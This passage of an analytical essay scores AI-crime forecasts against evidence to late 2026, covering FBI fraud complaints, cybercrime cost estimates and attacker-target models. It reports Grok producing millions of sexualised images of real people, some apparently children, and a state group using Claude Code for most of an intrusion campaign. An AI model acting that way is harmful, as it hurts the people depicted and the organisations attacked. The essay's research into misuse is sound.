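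This is weak evidence against the prediction about labour, because criminals may spend little on wages even when a crime needs a lot of talking, as romance-baiting gangs do. Of the seven crimes, investment and romance scams, which run largely on text messages, rank first and fifth by AI share. Tech support and government impersonation scams, which the FBI associates with call centres, rank fifteenth and nineteenth. AI may have taken over typing before telephone calls, but this explanation came from looking at the results, so it needs testing on new data.

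Complaints grew somewhat faster between 2024 and 2025 for crimes with a higher AI share (0.39), but losses did not (0.03). AI-related complaints are too few to account for much of the growth. Complaints about investment fraud rose by about 25,000 in 2025, and only 4,356 mentioned AI.

### Are AI-related frauds more costly?

The average AI-related complaint reports a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Again, much of the gap comes from investment fraud. If every AI-related complaint with a listed crime type had involved the average loss for that type, losses would have totaled $667 million. They actually totaled $799 million, 20% more. Investment fraud accounts for almost all of the excess, while AI-related romance and tech-support complaints report smaller losses than the average for their types.

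AI might help investment scammers take more from each victim. But people who have lost their life savings may also write more detailed complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. The FBI's totals fit both explanations.

### What a mention of AI means

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This includes complaints about scammers who cloned a relative's voice, but also complaints about fake funds that promised profits from AI trading software, where the scammers may not have used AI at all. The FBI's commentary describes scammers using AI to write messages and fake celebrity endorsements, but its tables don't separate scams that used AI from scams that only claimed to.

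This problem is probably worst for investment fraud, since AI is a fashionable investment. It tops both outcome rankings, but its label may be the least reliable.

Victims also miss AI that criminals used. The FBI acknowledges this for investment scams, and the email studies suggest a large gap between use and reporting. AI wrote at least 14% of the business email compromise messages that filters caught in April 2025, but only 0.5% of complaints about that crime mention AI. If the 14% also applies to the messages that fooled people, about one victim in 26 noticed. Familiarity with AI may also affect whether victims notice it. People aged 17 or younger mention AI in 2.7% of their complaints, compared with 1.6% for people aged 60 or over, though the two groups also suffer different crimes.

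The formula for AI-written email shows how much these errors matter. Here, the share of complaints that mention AI, which is 6% for investment fraud, equals s × r + (1 − s) × e, where s is the true share of investment frauds in which criminals used AI, r is the chance that a victim of such a fraud mentions AI, and e is the chance that any other victim mentions it, for example because AI was the bait. The values of r and e are unknown, so the table uses invented ones.

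| Victims of AI-assisted fraud who mention AI (r) | Other victims who mention AI (e) | True AI share (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 6% | 0% |

The same 6% could therefore appear whether criminals used AI in most investment frauds or in none. The ranking by AI share would still be correct if r and e were the same for every crime type and r was larger than e, but both almost certainly vary by type. A romance scam victim exchanges messages for weeks and may become suspicious of them, while a phishing victim may see a single text. Investigators could estimate the true shares by reading a random sample of complaints and recording whether AI was used as a tool, used as bait or only mentioned in passing.

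### Complaints missing from the table

Only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints are listed under a crime type. The other 8,868 (40%) have no listed type, compared with 24% of all complaints. In the extreme case that all 8,868 concerned phishing, it would move from last to second among crime types by AI share. The loss figures are more complete, with 89% of AI-related losses assigned to a type.

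Some categories also have very few complaints that mention AI: 16 for ransomware, 14 for SIM swaps, 13 for overpayment and 12 for botnets. Their order would change if a few people had described their cases differently. In counterfeiting and intellectual-property crime, 63 such complaints account for $10.1 million, more than the category's total losses in 2024. One or two very large claims may explain this figure, since people in their forties filed about a fifth of all complaints about this crime in 2025 but reported more than half of the losses.

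### Scaling up to unreported crime

Most victims never complain to the FBI, and several organisations have tried to estimate their losses. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) assumes that victims report about 14% of losses to the FBI, so it multiplies the FBI's figures by 7.1. In a July update, the federation applied this multiplier to the FBI's 2025 total and estimated losses of $148.2 billion.

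The 14% is the share of fraud victims who told the police, according to a government survey of adults described in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021). Only 10% told a federal consumer agency, a group that includes the FBI's complaint centre, and using that rate would raise the estimate to about $205 billion. But victims who went to the police had lost more on average than those who did not, so the share of losses reported is probably higher than the share of incidents reported, which would lower the estimate. The federation acknowledges that it applies the reporting rate for incidents to dollar losses.

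Multiplying every category by the same number leaves the rankings unchanged, so uneven reporting is a bigger threat to the test. Morgan found that about 37% of victims of relationship fraud told the police, compared with 10% of those who lost money on products or services. In the FBI data, romance and confidence fraud cost $929 million and non-delivery fraud $503 million. Dividing each by the closest reporting rate gives $2.5 billion for romance and $5.0 billion for non-delivery, which reverses their order. The survey included too few victims of investment fraud, the most important category, to give a reporting rate for it.

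Ransomware shows the same unevenness. The FBI's total of $32 million for 2025 is about 4% of the payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide.

Scaling up can also introduce mistakes. The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That figure is $893 million times 7.1, but it is already part of the total, because the FBI applies the AI label to complaints it has already counted. The multiplier also corrects only for victims who don't report the fraud, not for those who report it without realising that AI was involved.

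### How uncertain the totals are

Estimates of worldwide damage from cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) review 27 of them in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. To show how much the assumptions matter, they extrapolate from the FBI's 2024 total of $16.6 billion in reported losses. If losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy, the world loses about $630 billion if victims report 10% of their losses, and $70 billion if they report 90%.

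The highest estimates come from models of what attackers could destroy. Three models by the think tank RAND put the total cost at $0.8 trillion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two leave out the probability of an attack, and the second treats all of a company's assets as exposed, including physical ones such as cornfields. The third assumes that every company in an industry loses the same share of its revenue as companies that suffered unusually costly attacks.

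Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys that ask a random sample of people or businesses what they lost, since these don't depend on victims coming forward. They estimate the total cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

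Even this estimate depends heavily on single assumptions. The figure for individuals starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans, who had lost an average of $49 to six kinds of cybercrime. The researchers then guess what share of all cybercrime those six kinds represent. Their table lists 14%, but the formula printed with the result uses 30%. The estimated worldwide loss to individuals is about $210 billion with 30% and about $440 billion with 14%.

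These totals are too uncertain to show AI's effect. The FBI's $893 million is less than 0.2% of $500 billion, and even if AI raised worldwide damage by a fifth, the extra $100 billion would fall well within the confidence interval. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest looking for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in the workforce of fraud operations. Workforce data would also test the prediction about labour much more directly than victims' complaints, because a scam compound's managers know how many people they have replaced with software.

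## Abuse that is not done for money

Harassment and stalking ranked third among crime types by AI share in the FBI's 2025 complaints. They had ranked second from last by average loss the year before, so a forecaster who relied on payoffs would have missed them. The profit formula does even worse, because with V at zero it predicts that nobody would make a fake nude image of a classmate.

Becker's theory avoids this problem because Becker counted psychological satisfaction as part of an offender's gain. The same repair works for the profit formula. Let B be the most an attacker would give up for a success, whether that success brings money, revenge or a state secret. If B replaces k × V, a single attempt with no setup cost is worthwhile when

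**p × (1 − q) × B > c + a × L.**

Cost then matters for the same reason as in fraud. A small increase in the cost of an attempt stops many people if B is barely above that cost, but even a tenfold increase may stop nobody if B is thousands of times the cost.

### Fake nude images

Making a convincing fake nude image used to take skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that early face-swapping software was hard to use, so few people made such images, mostly of female celebrities. In 2023, sellers on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied charged about $1 a picture. By late December 2025, users of the social network X could get one free by posting a request to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

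From 31 December to 8 January, Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that at least 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised images of women. At the 2023 price of $1 each, these sexualised images would have cost users $1.8 million.

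Other estimates are of similar size. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, classified a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that the chatbot had made three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and the Center's at 11,400. The Center's total is not a count of abusive images. It includes men and counts swimwear as sexualised, and the Center's researchers didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate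 Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

The surge is a poor test of whether cost governs volume. Grok was already making images on request before 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and interest rose sharply, so the jump reflects publicity at least as much as price. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. That is better evidence, though not a clean experiment, because paying users are easier to identify and the public outcry had begun by then.

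A comparison with 4chan, an anonymous forum, also suggests that people make more sexualised fakes when it takes less effort. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 AI-made fakes on a 4chan board where people request sexual images, over 41 days in early 2026, or about 590 a day. Grok had produced about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Producers on 4chan mostly use open models, often with add-ons trained for the purpose, while Grok needed only a photo and a sentence. Hughes and colleagues similarly distinguish harm that takes specialist adaptation from harm that a public tool allows "out of the box". Effort can't explain all of the more than 300-fold gap, though, because X has far more users and many of Grok's images were milder.

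The evidence supports the idea that cost governs volume even when the payoff isn't money, at least for casual users who place little value on each picture. Cost limits committed producers less. The 4chan board is non-commercial, yet its most prolific producer made 780 items. Videos made up 34% of the fakes, although generating one through a paid service can cost about 17 times as much as generating an image. Some producers avoid that price by running models on their own computers, but video requires more expensive hardware.

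As fake images have become cheaper to make, people also seem to have made them of more obscure targets, as the economic models predict. Ordinary people were the targets of 55.8% of the 4chan fakes, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier studies included MrDeepFakes, a site that allowed only fakes of celebrities. The software that sorted celebrities from other people was also wrong in 12% of test cases, but even if every error had counted a celebrity as an ordinary person, the share would still be about 44%. A plausible reason for the shift is that fakes once required many photos, which made celebrities the easiest targets. Newer methods can learn a person's likeness from 20 photos, and some websites need only one.

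Many of those websites charge for the service, so the original profit formula applies to their operators even if their customers aren't seeking money.

### Restrictions and inquiries

In mid-January, X said it would stop letting anyone use Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing. The account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website kept making sexual images in private, so the fall in public images overstates the fall in total images by an unknown amount. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that an investigation in June found Grok still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women.

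Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. The British regulator started its inquiry on 12 January. In October it narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content, but had not yet reached a provisional finding (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). The regulator can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission's inquiry was also unresolved in early December. X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok (Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026)).

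An EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The leading sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October. One day is too short to judge the ban. Its penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, fall on companies. They hardly change a user's own risk of punishment, and affect users mainly by making the tools harder to find, which raises c.

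### Spies and their targets

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets, and Claude Code did 80–90% of the work of breaking in and sorting stolen data. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the login details that Claude Code listed as found didn't work.

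A spy agency has a budget and a list of targets, and gains nothing from breaking into an easier network that lacks the secrets it wants. Raising the cost per attempt therefore does little to deter it. In the AI Security Institute's hardest network test, the median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, attacking 30 networks would cost about $5,000. Making the attacks ten times as expensive would add about $45,000, less than a year's pay at the average US wage.

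Saving staff time could matter more, because the number of skilled staff limits how many targets an agency can handle. If AI does 80–90% of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the same staff can attack five to ten times as many organisations. The agency would have attacked its top targets anyway, but it can now attack lower-priority ones too. The prediction that cheaper attacks reach smaller targets may therefore also hold for espionage, with the important saving being staff time rather than money.

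Two cases from 2026 show that an attacker's employer is a poor guide to what the attacker wants. The suspected Chinese campaign that used the PHP2Shell flaws looks like espionage, though it may not have used AI. The North Korean hackers the FBI blames for the Binance theft took money, so the ordinary profit formula fits them even if they worked for a state.

### How the target changes with the attacker

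A forecaster can deal with such differences by modelling each type of attacker separately. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) does this for financial firms whose AI agents all depend on one provider's model. An attacker can target a single firm, or the provider, which harms every firm at once. The provider is better defended, and anyone who attacks it is more likely to be identified and face retaliation.

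Suppose each affected firm suffers one unit of damage, to which the attacker gives a weight w. Striking the provider is worth w times the number of firms, minus the cost of the attack and the expected punishment. Striking one firm is worth w minus a smaller cost, with negligible punishment. The provider is therefore the better target when

**number of firms > 1 + (extra cost + expected punishment)/w.**

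Nagaraj and Lee describe a profit-maximiser, a state that prepares to disrupt another country's economy, and a pure disruptor. They model the last two the same way mathematically, since both care a lot about damage and little about punishment. The values in the table are invented.

| Attacker | Weight on damage (w) | Extra cost | Expected punishment | Prefers the provider above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
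| Profit-maximiser | 1 | 20 | 15 | 36 firms |
| State or pure disruptor | 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 firms |

If 20 firms share a model, the profit-maximiser attacks one of them and the disruptor attacks the provider. Nagaraj and Lee's own example, also illustrative, gives thresholds of 35.8 and 4.7 AI agents. A spy fits neither row, because someone who wants one bank's records gains nothing from the other 19 firms and will attack the provider only if that is the best way into the bank.

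Nagaraj and Lee expect criminals to spread their attacks across individual firms with weak defences. But CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations through one file-transfer product, and a ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider. Both cases fit the formula, because the number of victims in each is above the profit-maximiser's threshold in the table. But the formula assumes that a criminal's gain rises in proportion to the damage, and Nagaraj and Lee say elsewhere that it levels off. In extortion, the gain depends on how many victims pay, and only about a quarter of CL0P's victims paid.

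The type of attacker also affects displacement. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable methods. In their example, the undetectable methods get 14% of the effort when defenders spend nothing on detection and almost all of it when they spend heavily. Fixed effort is a reasonable assumption for an agency that will use up its budget anyway. Because fraudsters can quit instead, the assumption would exaggerate displacement among them.

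### Sabotage and mass harm

Attacks meant to destroy infrastructure or kill many people are the hardest to forecast. Few people attempt them, nobody can put a monetary value on what success means to those people, and there are too few past cases to give a base rate. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 20 years, and its chance was the same every year, that record is compatible with an annual chance of anything from zero to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The persistence baseline would predict no attacks, which would usually be right but give no warning of the first one.

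Nagaraj and Lee argue that most recorded incidents come from criminals, who tend to avoid the targets that a disruptor would choose. In one of their examples, the attacker has a 5% chance of being a disruptor, and disruptors succeed 80% of the time. The worst 4% of outcomes are then all disruptors' successful attacks on the provider, so the average loss in that 4% is the same whatever the criminals do. But the 5% is an assumption. If it were 0.5%, these attacks would make up only the worst 0.4% of outcomes. More data on ordinary crime wouldn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

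The number of serious attempts depends on how many people want to cause mass harm and what share of them are able to try. Cost models can still help estimate that share, and experiments can show whether AI makes a difficult step feasible for less skilled people. But these experiments don't measure how many people want to cause mass harm, so even a good estimate of AI's effect on ability isn't enough to forecast attacks.

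### Choosing the payoffs afterwards

If a payoff can be anything an attacker values, the model can be made to fit any outcome after the fact. Suppose ten firms depend on a provider, attacking the provider costs an extra 20, and the attacker fears no punishment. A forecaster can conclude that w was above 2.2 if the attacker strikes the provider, or below 2.2 if the attacker strikes a single firm. The model fits both outcomes because nobody measured w beforehand. Including several types of attacker makes this worse, since the forecaster can also decide afterwards which type the attacker was.

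The objection is much weaker if forecasters estimate payoffs from evidence other than the outcome they want to predict. For example, some people paid $1 for a fake image in 2023, so the image was worth at least $1 to them. Forecasters can also predict how attackers will respond to a change in cost without knowing B exactly. If a new fee reduced espionage as sharply as it reduced casual image-making, that would be evidence against the claim that spies value their targets very highly. For image-making, researchers can observe millions of decisions before and after such a change. The objection still holds for sabotage, which has neither prices nor enough repeated decisions to estimate a payoff.

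## Forecasts made in advance and how they fared

A forecaster who publishes a prediction in advance can't adjust the assumed payoffs to fit what happened. Since 2018, several groups have used attackers' costs and payoffs to predict AI misuse, and by late 2026 there is enough evidence to score most of their predictions. Nearly all the groups correctly predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper and more common. They were less accurate about which crimes, attackers and victims would be involved, and when.

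### What the forecasters expected

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) started from the trade-off between mass and targeted attacks. They expected that if AI did the research and writing, more people could carry out spear phishing, and attackers could send tailored emails in bulk and be less choosy about targets. Attackers might not need to speak the victim's language. The forecast covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it applied only if defenders failed to prepare.

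In February 2019, University College London (UCL) brought together 31 people from universities, companies, police and government to rank 20 crimes that AI might enable, as Greatrix (2020), in *AI enabled future crime*, describes. Small groups rated each crime for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers then combined the ratings:

**score = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit).**

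The first sum represents the chance that the crime succeeds, and the second how bad it would be. A crime therefore scores low if it would be devastating but nobody can carry it out, or if it is easy but does little damage. The workshop, which looked up to 15 years ahead, ranked fake audio and video as the greatest concern. Tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons were also among the top six, while stalking, fake reviews and the manipulation of search rankings were among the bottom six.

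Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, started from Herley's point that scammers tell absurd stories to filter out sceptics, because handling each reply takes labour. They argued that with chatbots, one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. Scammers could then use subtler stories, which would fool people who would never believe in a Nigerian prince.

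The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses standard probability terms in its forecasts. In January 2024, it judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by helping attackers research and deceive their targets. In May 2025, it predicted in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that there would be more attacks on systems missing security fixes, and judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027".

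Other forecasts concern how criminal businesses are organised. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, written around 2024, Garg and Dev point out that a ransomware operation with many separate suppliers is only as reliable as the worst of them. They predict that AI will let gangs do more of the work themselves, and that a few large criminal organisations will end up selling AI-based tools to everyone else.

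Two papers from 2025 forecast who the new victims would be. Carlini and colleagues expected criminals to attack rarely used software and to tailor extortion to each victim. Murphy and Stone (2025) similarly argued in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many badly defended firms escape attack only because skilled attackers are scarce, and many people with the right skills prefer well-paid legitimate jobs. They expected AI to end this protection by making attacks cheaper, letting less skilled people carry them out, and making culprits harder to identify.

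In the table, "place" means which crimes, attackers or victims a forecast singled out.

| Forecast | Claim | Score in late 2026 | Main error or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | More attackers send tailored phishing in bulk | Partly borne out | Place |
| UCL workshop, 2019 | Fake audio and video are a top concern, abuse of single individuals a minor one | Partly borne out | Place |
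| UCL workshop, 2019 | Driverless vehicles become weapons | Not yet testable | Period runs to 2034 |
| Schneier and Raghavan, 2023 | One scammer runs thousands of convincing conversations | Partly borne out | Place and timing |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Attacks grow in volume and impact, mainly through better deception | Partly borne out | AI's contribution unclear |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI helps novices more than organised gangs with malware and other attack tools | Wrong | Place |
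| Garg and Dev, around 2024 | A few criminal suppliers dominate | Wrong so far | Place |
| NCSC, May 2025 | More attacks use known weaknesses | Borne out | None |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Not yet testable | Probably timing |
| Carlini and colleagues, May 2025 | Rarely used software becomes worth attacking | Partly borne out | Place |
| Carlini and colleagues, May 2025 | Criminals tailor extortion to each victim on a large scale | Not yet testable | No deadline |
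| Carlini and colleagues, May 2025 | States gain little from current models | Wrong | Place |
| Murphy and Stone, August 2025 | Fewer badly defended firms escape attack | Partly borne out | Little data on small firms |

### Direction

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, so the number could only rise, and that direction was easy to forecast. By April 2025, AI was writing at least half of the spam that one company's filters caught.

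It was harder to predict whether attacks would also do more damage. The NCSC expected both the volume and the impact of attacks to increase, and said that these increases, along with more complex attacks, would show that attackers were using AI effectively. The evidence from ransomware is mixed, since gangs claimed far more attacks in 2025 but took in no more money. The NCSC's indicator also can't distinguish the effect of AI from other causes, such as more gangs entering the business, which would have increased attacks even without AI.

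More direct evidence came on 24 November 2026, when the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers ran security-testing software with cheap open models, or with commercial models they had bought access to from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, as the NCSC had predicted in 2025. The agency is judging its own forecast, so an independent count would be stronger evidence.

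The 2025 assessment also correctly predicted that attackers would exploit flaws sooner and sooner after disclosure. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026.

### Place

Brundage and colleagues expected spear phishing to grow relative to ordinary phishing. AI did make tailored emails far cheaper to produce, but in April 2025 the AI-generated share of spam was more than three times that of business email compromise. Attackers had found at least as much use for AI in crude mass email, where the trade-off between scale and tailoring had never been a problem. Tailored phishing may still have grown faster, because these figures don't measure how many emails of each kind attackers sent.

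The UCL delegates rated stalking and coercive abuse low because such abuse targets one person at a time and, they thought, couldn't operate at scale. Seven years later, harassment and stalking ranked near the top of the FBI's crime types by AI share, and such abuse had reached an enormous scale through Grok. The delegates ranked fake video highest, but the uses they discussed were tricking elderly parents, getting into secure systems and discrediting public figures. They also gave a low rating to manipulating search rankings, which became one of the first uses of AI to catch on in criminal forums. They were ranking crimes by concern, though, and criminals can adopt AI early for something that does little harm, so that rating wasn't strictly a mistake.

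One of the workshop's less prominent ideas has held up well. Delegates judged "snake oil", the sale of worthless products that supposedly use AI, to be extremely easy and potentially very profitable. Fake investment funds that promise returns from AI trading fit this description, though they make up an unknown share of the AI-related investment fraud recorded by the FBI.

Schneier and Raghavan were right that persuasion takes a great deal of labour, but they said little about what that labour costs. They supposed that AI would replace the people whom gangs force to run scams in Asian compounds. According to insiders, though, trafficked workers still cost gangs less than full automation. The clearest case of one operator running thousands of conversations was the studio behind the fake dating apps, rather than a scam compound.

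The NCSC made a different mistake about who would benefit. In 2024 it expected AI to help novices moderately with malware and other attack tools, and organised criminals only minimally. But on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, AI helped experienced programmers much more than beginners, and the most striking intrusions of 2026 involved suspected members of an established extortion group.

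In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought that states would gain little from the models then available, since states already had all the resources they needed. Six months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign. This doesn't strictly disprove the forecast, which covered only the models available in May. But the reasoning was weak, because even a rich agency has a limited number of skilled staff.

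A few large groups have not taken control of the ransomware business, since the ten largest account for less than half of the activity. Garg and Dev's forecast allowed for many small gangs as long as they bought their tools from a few big criminal suppliers. The NCSC says that one hacking framework, Artex, seems to dominate at the moment, but that such frameworks started out as tools for testing security. Criminals had less reason to build a monopoly in AI tools when they could misuse legitimate ones.

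In most of these errors, the forecasters worked out what AI would make cheaper but gave less attention to what attackers were already using and how much it cost them.

### Small firms and obscure software

The prediction that cheaper attacks will reach smaller and more obscure targets overlaps with the forecasts by Murphy and Stone and by Carlini and colleagues. Testing the prediction requires separating small targets from badly defended ones.

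Many British businesses are badly defended. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 government survey in which only 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained staff in cybersecurity in the past year. Large companies can be just as careless. The credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and fixed most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

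Recent evidence suggests that attackers are reaching more organisations with poor defences. Besides the NCSC's report of a rise since September, the share of cases that the insurer Beazley attributed to exposed online services doubled in the third quarter of 2026. It is less clear that attackers are turning to small organisations. Only about 5% of Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026 had ten or fewer employees, and one reported victim of an attack with Artex was a large organisation, the European Commission. A rise in Coveware's share of small clients over several years would support the prediction, but one quarter can't show a trend.

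Surnow argues that small and foreign firms may suffer the heaviest losses because large companies get the best defensive AI first. Only about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview in the two months after its release, and an expansion raised the number to about 200, mostly multinationals. This could plausibly widen the security gap, but it isn't evidence that losses have shifted. Big companies paid the ransoms Surnow lists, including $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Small firms could become a larger share of victims while large ones continue to lose most of the money.

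Data on fraud against individuals offer a rough test. The FBI received about 25,000 more complaints of investment fraud in 2025 than in 2024, and the average loss fell from $137,100 to about $118,500. If the other complainants lost as much as in 2024, the additional ones lost about $83,000 each on average, or 40% less. One would expect this if scammers were increasingly targeting people with less money. But complaints of investment fraud that mention AI had an average loss of about $145,000, so the data don't link the smaller losses to AI. Competition between scammers for the same victims, or banks interrupting more frauds early, could also have lowered the average.

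Carlini and colleagues were right that obscure software is weakly defended. When they reported the flaws they had found in small browser extensions to the developers, only one replied and fixed the problem. Another developer had let a web address expire, so anyone could have bought it and used it to send malicious instructions to the extension's users. A ShinyHunters affiliate later searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, which showed that criminals are willing to look through software nobody had bothered with before.

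However, the best-known discoveries of 2026 were in some of the world's most popular software. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October alone, and major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Carlini and colleagues had assumed that AI would mainly find simple flaws in programs no expert had examined, an assumption that held for about a year. Most of these discoveries led to fixes, so they are better evidence about defenders than about attackers. The fixes may eventually push criminals towards obscure programs whose developers don't fix anything, but nobody has yet published a count of attacks by software popularity.

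The evidence therefore supports the prediction better for badly defended targets than for small ones. The largest measured shift towards obscure targets is still in fake nude images, from celebrities to ordinary people.

### Timing

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he expected models to solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

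Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is less critical of forecasters, though it covers only a single year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters have thus underestimated AI's hacking ability even when they did well in other areas.

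The NCSC's forecasts show the same bias. In 2024 it expected AI to give attackers minimal help over the next two years with lateral movement (spreading from one computer to the rest of a network). Three months after that period ended, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. In 2025 the agency thought skilled people would have to stay involved in advanced attacks, but in December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two models had taken over its hardest simulated network unaided. These tests had no active defenders, so the forecast about real attacks could still come true. But the NCSC itself titled a 2026 blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

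Forecasts about criminals' behaviour tended to err in the opposite direction, expecting change too early. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Public evidence of widespread use appeared only after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Schneier and Raghavan wrote in April 2023 that chatbots were about to transform scams, but the dating-app studio's almost fully automated operation came three years later. Criminals had to wait for models that were reliable and cheap enough, and some already had methods that worked.

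Forecasting misuse requires predicting both what AI will be able to do and how soon criminals will use it. If forecasters underestimate how fast AI will improve and overestimate how fast criminals will adopt it, the errors partly cancel out. The five-year period that Brundage and colleagues chose turned out about right, since ChatGPT appeared three months before it ended, and these offsetting errors may be the reason.

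The delay may also be shorter for intrusion than it was for scams. On 3 November 2026, officials said AI was uncovering far more flaws but they had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements may be about different things, since attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws. In its newest forecast, the agency says AI-powered malware will probably hit critical UK infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*). That forecast will test whether the agency has corrected for its earlier caution.

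### Against the persistence baseline

Every forecast beats the persistence baseline on whether criminals would use AI at all. In 2018 the baseline implied that almost none would, and it would have underestimated use in each year that use grew.

The baseline is much harder to beat at predicting which crimes would cost the most. None of the forecasters predicted each crime's share of attempts or losses, so nobody can calculate how well their rankings match the outcome, as one can for the FBI data. The UCL workshop came closest by ranking 20 crimes, but its list omitted investment fraud, which caused most AI-related losses in 2025 and which the baseline would have named.

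The forecasts that did best were the closest to the baseline. The NCSC predicted in 2025 that attackers would use AI to do more of what they already did. It kept to this view in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it said that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Forecasters who went further and predicted a new kind of criminal organisation or victim were wrong more often. But a forecast near the baseline does little to help defenders who want to know what will change.

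### Why the scores are uncertain

Six of the 13 claims in the table are "partly borne out", mostly because they were too vague to be clearly right or wrong. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to become less choosy about targets, but also expected attacks to become "finely targeted". Both can happen, because AI makes attempts cheaper and also helps attackers sort victims better. But a generous scorer could then count almost any trend as a success. The NCSC's "to 2027" is vague too, since it might mean the start or the end of that year. A claim such as "by December 2027, firms with fewer than 100 employees will make up 40% of this insurer's ransomware cases" would be much easier to score, though also much more likely to be wrong.

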